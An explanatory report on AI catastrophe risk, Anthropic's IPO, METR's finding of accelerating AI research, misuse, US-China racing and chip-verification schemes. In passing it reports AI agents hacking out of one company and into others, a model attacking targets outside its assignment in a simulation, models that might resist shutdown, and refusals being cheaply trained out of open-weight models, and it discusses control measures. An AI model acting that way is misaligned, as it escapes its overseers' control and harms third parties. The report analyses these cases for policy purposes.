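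Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone and before Coxon resigned. The timing looks suspicious at first because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing came about ten weeks before trading began, but Anthropic controlled only when the essays were published, not when its rival's accident happened.

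The price does little to support the marketing argument either. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Investors also had a plainer reason to buy, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year had grown by 1,300%, to $16.3 billion. Even so, the estimates might have been lower without the warnings.

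### The prospectus and the people with less to gain

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and that a model building its successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. Risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. In SpaceX's prospectus, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most about 15%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

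American law requires companies to disclose the risks to investors, and a company may be sued if a risk it left out comes true, so lawyers list almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. The prospectus is therefore poor evidence either that Anthropic's leaders expect a catastrophe or that they were advertising one.

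Coxon's own finances are more telling. He gave up his stake in Anthropic when he resigned, though he kept shares in OpenAI, which hopes to list in 2027. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity. If he does, he will have little to gain from exciting investors.

Several of the best-known warnings come from people who are not selling AI. Russell is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. The founders of Anthropic were worried about safety when they left OpenAI in 2021, two years before they had a product. In Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute offers a reason the companies are now asking for rules. He thinks they believed they had AI under control until they saw agents hack their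 way out of one company and into another.

In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published in Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall points to a different weakness. He finds the same circles everywhere among AI developers and safety campaigners: rationalists, who try to reason better about unusual questions; effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers; and longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. If he is right, many insiders probably mean what they say, which weakens the argument that their warnings are marketing. But if they learned the belief from one another, their agreement is also weaker evidence for it than if they had reached it separately.

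The listing allows a better test, because researchers can now check whether Anthropic's shares rise relative to other technology shares on days when its staff issue new warnings. They would have to exclude days when the company also announced a new model or a large contract.

### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Even a sincere warning can lead to a rule that protects the largest companies. If outside evaluators, audits and secure buildings cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of what Anthropic raised in November, but half the money of a start-up with $100 million. A company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule hurts its competitors more, and economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs".

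In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules win support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or show whether the ban was a good idea. The useful question about AI laws is who would have to pay. The Californian and European laws, like Amodei's plan, fall mainly on the largest developers, so the start-up in the example would usually avoid the cost, but a well-funded challenger would not.

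The industry's political spending suggests that it is divided over regulation, with some money coming from groups that want guardrails and some from groups that want fewer. Groups aligned with AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $127 million on more than 100 congressional primaries in 2026 and won about 90% of them, The New Republic reports, citing Politico. Anthropic's prospectus lists "sweeping regulatory responses" among the risks to its business. The company's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden stronger state rules, gives critics a better reason for suspicion than its warnings do.

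### What these critics would regulate

Few of the critics want to leave the companies alone.

| Critic | What they want |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor (AI as Normal Technology) | Liability for what a company's agents do, standards for how companies govern themselves, and money for controlling agents and for defences against particular risks |
| Bremmer (GZERO Media) | An independent international body for AI, modelled on a central bank |
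| The Korea Times | Confidential reports of dangerous abilities and incidents, clearer liability, outside audits and money for testing |
| Washington Post editorial (The Week) | Lawsuits and heavy damages, in preference to new rules about an unknowable future |
| The New Republic | Comprehensive rules on safety and control, as for nuclear weapons |

People who fear extinction could also support much of this list, including the audits and incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor even describe standards for company governance as a way to "pace the frontier". Unlike many safety researchers, they think additional money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. Alignment work changes the model itself, while control restricts it from outside, for example by cutting off its internet access and monitoring what it does. They argue that known control methods would have stopped the Hugging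 Face attack, but OpenAI did not use them. They do not consider control solved, and they expect it to become harder as agents improve.

Liability would fill a gap, because a victim can sue a company for carelessness, which the main federal hacking law generally does not punish. The threat of damages would also give developers a reason to fix their tests without waiting for a rule. Ezra Klein of The New York Times objects that punishing those responsible would not help if AI ran amok.

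His objection is strongest for the largest disasters. Suppose a careless test did $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, based on its outstanding shares, so even if a court could take the company's entire value, most of the damage would go uncompensated. A company that cannot lose more than it owns has too little reason to prevent losses beyond that point, and after an extinction nobody could sue. American law partly addresses this problem for nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay something for the risk in advance, but insurers would first need to estimate the probability of such a disaster, which these critics say nobody can do.

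## How likely and how near a catastrophe is

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from under 1% to 25%, partly because people are answering different questions.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which GZERO Media rounded to 10%. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei may be no more pessimistic than Hubinger, because he set no deadline and his phrase could cover a war or a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

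The two best-known surveys are older. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events.

| Who | What might happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
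| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
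| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |

Hubinger gives a much higher figure than the superforecasters, for a much shorter period. But even the lowest figure, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Most governments would regulate an industry that posed a risk of that size.

### What a 10% chance means

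A 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly figure. If the yearly risk, *p*, were constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this to 90% gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. At that yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years would be about 27%.

Hubinger fears superintelligence more than present models, so most of his 10% presumably falls in the later years. Someone who expected an engineered epidemic in 2027 could give the same total but have quite different priorities.

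All these numbers are judgements, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how inconsistent such judgements are. Some researchers were asked how likely it was that any advance in AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same disaster happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, although losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

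Forecasters' records on smaller questions help a little in judging their estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to trust their long timelines less. This error is weak evidence about their estimates of the danger, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves can still be right that people will keep control of it.

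Governments can also prepare without agreeing on a probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would estimate what a given disaster would cost, which is easier than predicting whether it will happen.

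### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the disagreement about timing is over whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the next two years would bring as much as the previous four.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They saw test scores for unreleased models and held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes much of the report.

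METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Since October 2025 their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks the true figure for well-specified tasks is around 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

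The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

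The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start adding computing power faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI, though METR considers that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, a company moving at twice its old pace would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

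METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests one. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. By April, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A good idea from people can cause such an acceleration, so faster progress alone does not prove that AI is improving AI.

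### Why the other measures disagree

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, those using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had criticised a similar survey in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research (METR, 2026).

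Even if the staff were right about their own speedup, the company would not work 12 times as fast. If a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time. That is about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for the whole company.

Anthropic's automation index measures who does the work. In August, the share of research that Claude "leads" was 26%, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That share could rise without research getting any faster if Claude were taking over the easier tasks. It could also stay at zero while people who led every task worked much faster with AI's help.

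In September Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of its pace. A true figure of 1.5 would fit both this and METR's finding. But METR had newer data, including scores from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's estimate is the better guide to October, though one company's figure for a single year is weak evidence for predicting the next.

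In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. He accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

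A company can double its pace of progress once and then level off. Progress keeps accelerating only if each AI model speeds up work on the next by more than that work gets harder. In a July article for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced an economic model of whether this feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether each new model speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. As a made-up example, suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work because researchers have used up the easier ideas. The next round then takes 1.3/1.2 times as long as the last, or 8% longer, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. If each model made research 40% faster, the next round would be 7% shorter, and the one after that shorter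 again.

Anthropic probably has not reached the second case. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and it concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. As long as people have to make those contributions, a round cannot be shorter than the time they need. METR saw signs, however, that AI would soon contribute more independently. It found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would halt progress within 12 months, but it changed its view of these limits several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its current one.

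The evidence from public models agrees with the evidence from internal ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. If that continues, outsiders will find it harder to tell when the second case has begun.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

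### Fast and slow forecasts

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. The group called this plausible, though its own median dates were somewhat later. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated six months of self-rated data from Anthropic's automation index over the following sixteen months and got near-full automation by the end of 2027.

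FRI's expert panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) far later. In a survey from April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was 2050, and the median among superforecasters was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely.

The two groups disagree less than the gap of more than twenty years suggests, because FRI set a very demanding test. A system must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who fear loss of control worry about AI automating most AI research, which could happen years before AI could also replace the best lawyers and accountants. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face attack and METR's autumn assessment.

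Some of the difference reflects real disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects the length of task that AI can complete to keep doubling every four to four and a half months, or to grow six to eight times a year. Many of FRI's experts must expect that trend to slow, or to matter less outside software than it does in tests. Recent forecasting errors support the faster forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and is not an AI sceptic, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. But forecasters who were too slow about coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may still be right about work that is harder to check.

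### Misuse needs no self-improving AI

The danger of misuse does not depend on any of these dates, because a criminal can do harm with a model that already exists. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of how a major terrorist attack using AI might happen. The study defines a major incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these thresholds come from laws on frontier AI.

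Those thresholds are far below extinction, and attackers have passed both without AI. Bombers have often killed more than 50 people, and the White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. Someone can therefore think the Belfer Center's event is quite likely and Hubinger's is almost impossible. Investigators would also have to show that AI made a difference to an attack, and Britain has so far published little evidence that it did in the attack on its work and pensions ministry.

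Casper expects the harm to come from open-weight models or from closed ones with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can combine training, filters and monitoring of users, which he thinks works well when done properly. Training away an open-weight model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most. Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he expects an open model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

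He says that "something's eventually going to happen", and that the trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but he gives no probability. He argues that every harmful ability AI acquires eventually spreads. That is a good reason to expect more people to be able to attack, but a weaker basis for predicting how many will try. The argument is strongest for hacking, where criminals already make money from attacks.

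He is less certain about biological and chemical weapons, because there is less open research on them and there have been no major incidents. He mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin, a poison. The case shows that would-be attackers ask for such help, but not how much they get.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the only randomised trial of that question in a real laboratory, run in summer 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

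The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis of all the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into capable virologists. It can't rule out a modest benefit, it did not test people with scientific training, and the models are now more than a year out of date.

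### What should change people's minds

People who expect runaway progress soon would have reason to expect it later if Anthropic's scores return to their old rate of growth while its staff rely on AI even more. That would suggest that harder work was cancelling out AI's help, as in the first made-up case. They would have a similar reason if a second access review traced most of the 2025 and 2026 gains to reasoning models.

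People who regard AI as a normal technology should move their forecasts earlier if METR finds the same acceleration at other developers and on tasks without a clear right answer. The clearest sign would be a company training a better model with AI making the main research decisions. An easier check would be to repeat this summer's two case studies and see whether the researchers now accept the AI agents' results.

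For officials who put the American lead first, the useful evidence is whether unsanctioned behaviour becomes more or less common as models improve. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol did. If the next few models continue that pattern despite better training, the country leading the field will be the first to face the danger. If such behaviour becomes rarer as ability rises, the case for continuing development becomes stronger, and supporters of a ban would have to explain why they expect the improvement not to last.

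Two results on misuse may come fairly soon. If Casper is right about open-weight models, security agencies should see costlier attacks within months of the release of an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5. A year without such attacks after the release would be evidence against his view. For biology, researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current models and add a group of trained scientists. If a quarter of the beginners with AI finished the core tasks while the internet group stayed near 6%, the case for restricting those models would no longer depend on views about superintelligence.

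## Whether a slowdown could be matched by China and verified

People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about slowing down, because American restraint might let China take the lead. Trump's officials expect that it would. Amodei would negotiate with Beijing while keeping American export controls. Sanders and Casar would halt development at home first and then seek a treaty. The choice between these positions depends on what each government wants, how large the American lead is, and whether either country could detect cheating by the other.

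### The race as a choice for two countries

Suppose the United States and China can each either slow AI development or race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second the Chinese.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

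Both countries do best if both slow down. But a country that slows down alone gets its worst outcome, so a government that distrusts its rival will race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

If the rankings also measure how much each outcome is worth, the United States should slow when the chance *q* that China will do the same is greater than 1/2, because that is when 4*q* + (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Inspections could help by giving each side more reason to trust the other.

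Suppose that racing also endangers the country that does it, because its own systems might escape its control. If that danger lowers both American scores in the bottom row by *c* points, the United States should slow when *q* > (1 − *c*)/2. With *c* at half a point, it should slow if the chance that China will slow is above one in four. With *c* above one point, it should slow whatever China does. Häggström assumes a high *c* in advising Amodei to stop even if competitors don't, while Clayton argues as if *c* were close to zero.

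But *c* includes only the danger that American development adds. If a Chinese company would build the same uncontrollable system a few months later, an American halt would only postpone the disaster. Anyone who wants the United States to stop alone has to explain how those months would be used.

An accident in one country can also harm others. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. So each government has reason to care how carefully its rival tests AI, even if it wants to win the AI race.

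The table would be wrong if either government preferred racing against a slower rival to a slowdown by both. Swapping that government's 4 and 3 would give it the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Trust would then not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties. Some official statements suggest such a preference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

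### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch put that gap at about three months in late 2025, and Britain's AISI put it at four to eight months in December 2025. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far China trails.

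These estimates are about a year old and compare only released models, so they leave out those that American companies use only internally, which may be months ahead. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to five months, as AISI's figures on hacking suggest, a seven-month lead means that American models can handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can.

The American lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If Chinese companies kept their pace, they would catch up in about seven months if American companies stood still, or about 14 if they worked at half speed. It would probably take longer, because Chinese developers learn from American releases and would have less to copy. In September Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of agents was 6 to 12 months away. If he is right and the lag is seven months, a Chinese developer could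 build something similar between October 2027 and April 2028.

### Chips and stolen weights

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by restricting China's access to AI chips. It introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 Biden extended the licence requirement to the whole world, but in May Trump announced that he would not enforce the new rule. That left Chinese companies able to rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

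The Commerce Department moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. By 4 December, Chinese companies had four main routes to computing power.

| Route | American rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's newest chips | Banned | Smuggling |
| Buying the H200, an older Nvidia chip | Licences, case by case, since January 2026 | Large approvals |
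| Renting chips in other countries | Licence for large amounts of computing power | Existing suppliers have until February 2027; some commercial uses are exempt |
| Buying Chinese chips | None | The United States cannot control the supply |

China had rented an estimated 24% of its AI computing power, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the new rule a big shift. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on an investor website, reports that several Chinese laboratories are already lengthening their release cycles from six months to a year or more. If so, the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen in 2027.

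The H200 sales work in the other direction. Trump agreed to them in December 2025, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By the end of May his administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports a projection that China's computing power at the end of 2026 will equal about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the approved chips would supply about half of that total if they were all H200s and all reached their buyers. But Bessent reports a "paucity of orders", and Beijing has reportedly told some companies to buy the H200 only in special circumstances.

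Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. No one knows how many chips have been smuggled, which matters for any treaty that relies on counting them.

Supporters of pacing disagree with China about what the controls are for. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking coordination, and Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Controls are useful in a negotiation only if Washington might ease them, but easing them would help China catch up if the agreement later failed.

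Theft of model weights could erase the lead much faster than chip sales could, because the thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but he names no case. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and would not automatically learn how to build the next one, though this second limit weakens as models get better at AI research. A slowdown with poor security could therefore give a rival more time to steal the best model and use it to catch up. For that reason, Anthropic's decision to delay training while it protects its weights makes sense even to people who put the American lead first.

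### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week (SCMP, 2026). Officials met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the dialogue the countries' first on AI, though Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September talks as part of wider consultations on trade.

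At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

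It is unclear whether that meeting took place as planned. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. The American and Chinese accounts describe a conversation between the presidents but mention no separate session of officials and experts.

Bessent expects the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, he added that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Xi described the aim more broadly, asking both countries to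 guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". This was a change of position, since he had spent September dismissing guardrails. But he did not say what the joint guardrails would contain or when they would be set up, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips.

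The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably cover cases in which an AI agent enters computer systems in either country without permission. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents. In July, the US government could not have warned China about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew what they were doing.

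A communication channel can prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not slow AI development. The United Nations has not brought about a slowdown either. On 23 September, the day Xi landed near Washington, Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. The council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it cannot replace an agreement between the two.

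### How China describes the danger

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more readily than many of their American counterparts. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States had a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

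Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One would bar any system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. It addresses a concern close to Amodei's about recursive self-improvement, and it came more than two years before his essays.

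Wang also wants "globally applicable rules and standards" and shared prosperity, whereas Washington has concentrated on a channel between the two governments. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). The outlet also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected the US to tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rule will have confirmed that expectation. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful after the May summit, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

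These statements show that Chinese leaders know the argument about loss of control and are willing to repeat it. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a burdensome limit. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it when discussing threats to the Communist Party's authority, so "AI safety" can cover censorship as well as AI agents that escape human control. A rule that made Chinese developers test for loss of control, and delay models that failed, would be better evidence than more statements.

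### How inspectors could check a limit

A treaty could start by counting advanced chips, because few companies can make them and training a frontier model takes thousands. The count would have to be accurate. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents projected for China, those 17,000 could be used to reach the training threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill in under three weeks, though training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take nearly two and a half years. If inspectors missed 10%, training a model on that scale would take about three months.

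A nearly complete count could therefore be enough to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but not on runs at the bill's threshold. The limit would also need to fall as training becomes more efficient.

Some of the technology for counting chips already exists. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips. The company says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors, and that it will keep inspecting customers' sites in person. But Nvidia built the tool to enforce American rules, and it does not cover Chinese-made chips. Beijing is also unlikely to trust it, given that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained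 tracking features.

Governments can look for hidden chips by watching for data centres. With cooling, an H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 170,000 would draw about 240 megawatts, enough to show up in satellite images and electricity records. A site with 17,000 would need about 24 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. From outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model also looks much like one that answers customers' questions.

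Inspectors need evidence from the chips themselves to tell these apart. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the records. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The check would again miss any chips that the country never declared.

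Inspectors might also steal the AI models they came to check. The New START treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting each side cover its nuclear warheads so that the other could count them without seeing their design. AI inspectors would need to confirm what a computation did without copying the model's weights, which is much harder than counting covered objects.

Embedded evaluators could see things that chips do not record, such as a company's research plans and how its staff use a new model. But they would miss a secret project in another building, and even a willing company may restrict their access. Neither country is likely to admit the other's citizens to its best laboratories, so the evaluators might have to come from a neutral country or an international body.

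The rules that supporters of pacing most want are the hardest to verify. Amodei's waiting period limits how a company uses a model it has already trained. Chips do the same kind of calculation whether that model is helping to design the next one or writing code for a bank, so inspectors would have to rely on logs and on people inside the company. A ceiling on the size of training runs would be much easier to check, but it would do less to limit self-improvement.

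The most detailed technical review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), is cautiously optimistic. It describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Nvidia's software does not change that assessment, because it shows a chip's location but not what the chip is computing.

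The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, applied to launchers because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. A first AI agreement would probably have to make a similar compromise and cover large data centres before it covered research. The American and Chinese governments could test the verification methods on one data centre each, and let engineers from both sides try to cheat, before either had to rely on the results.
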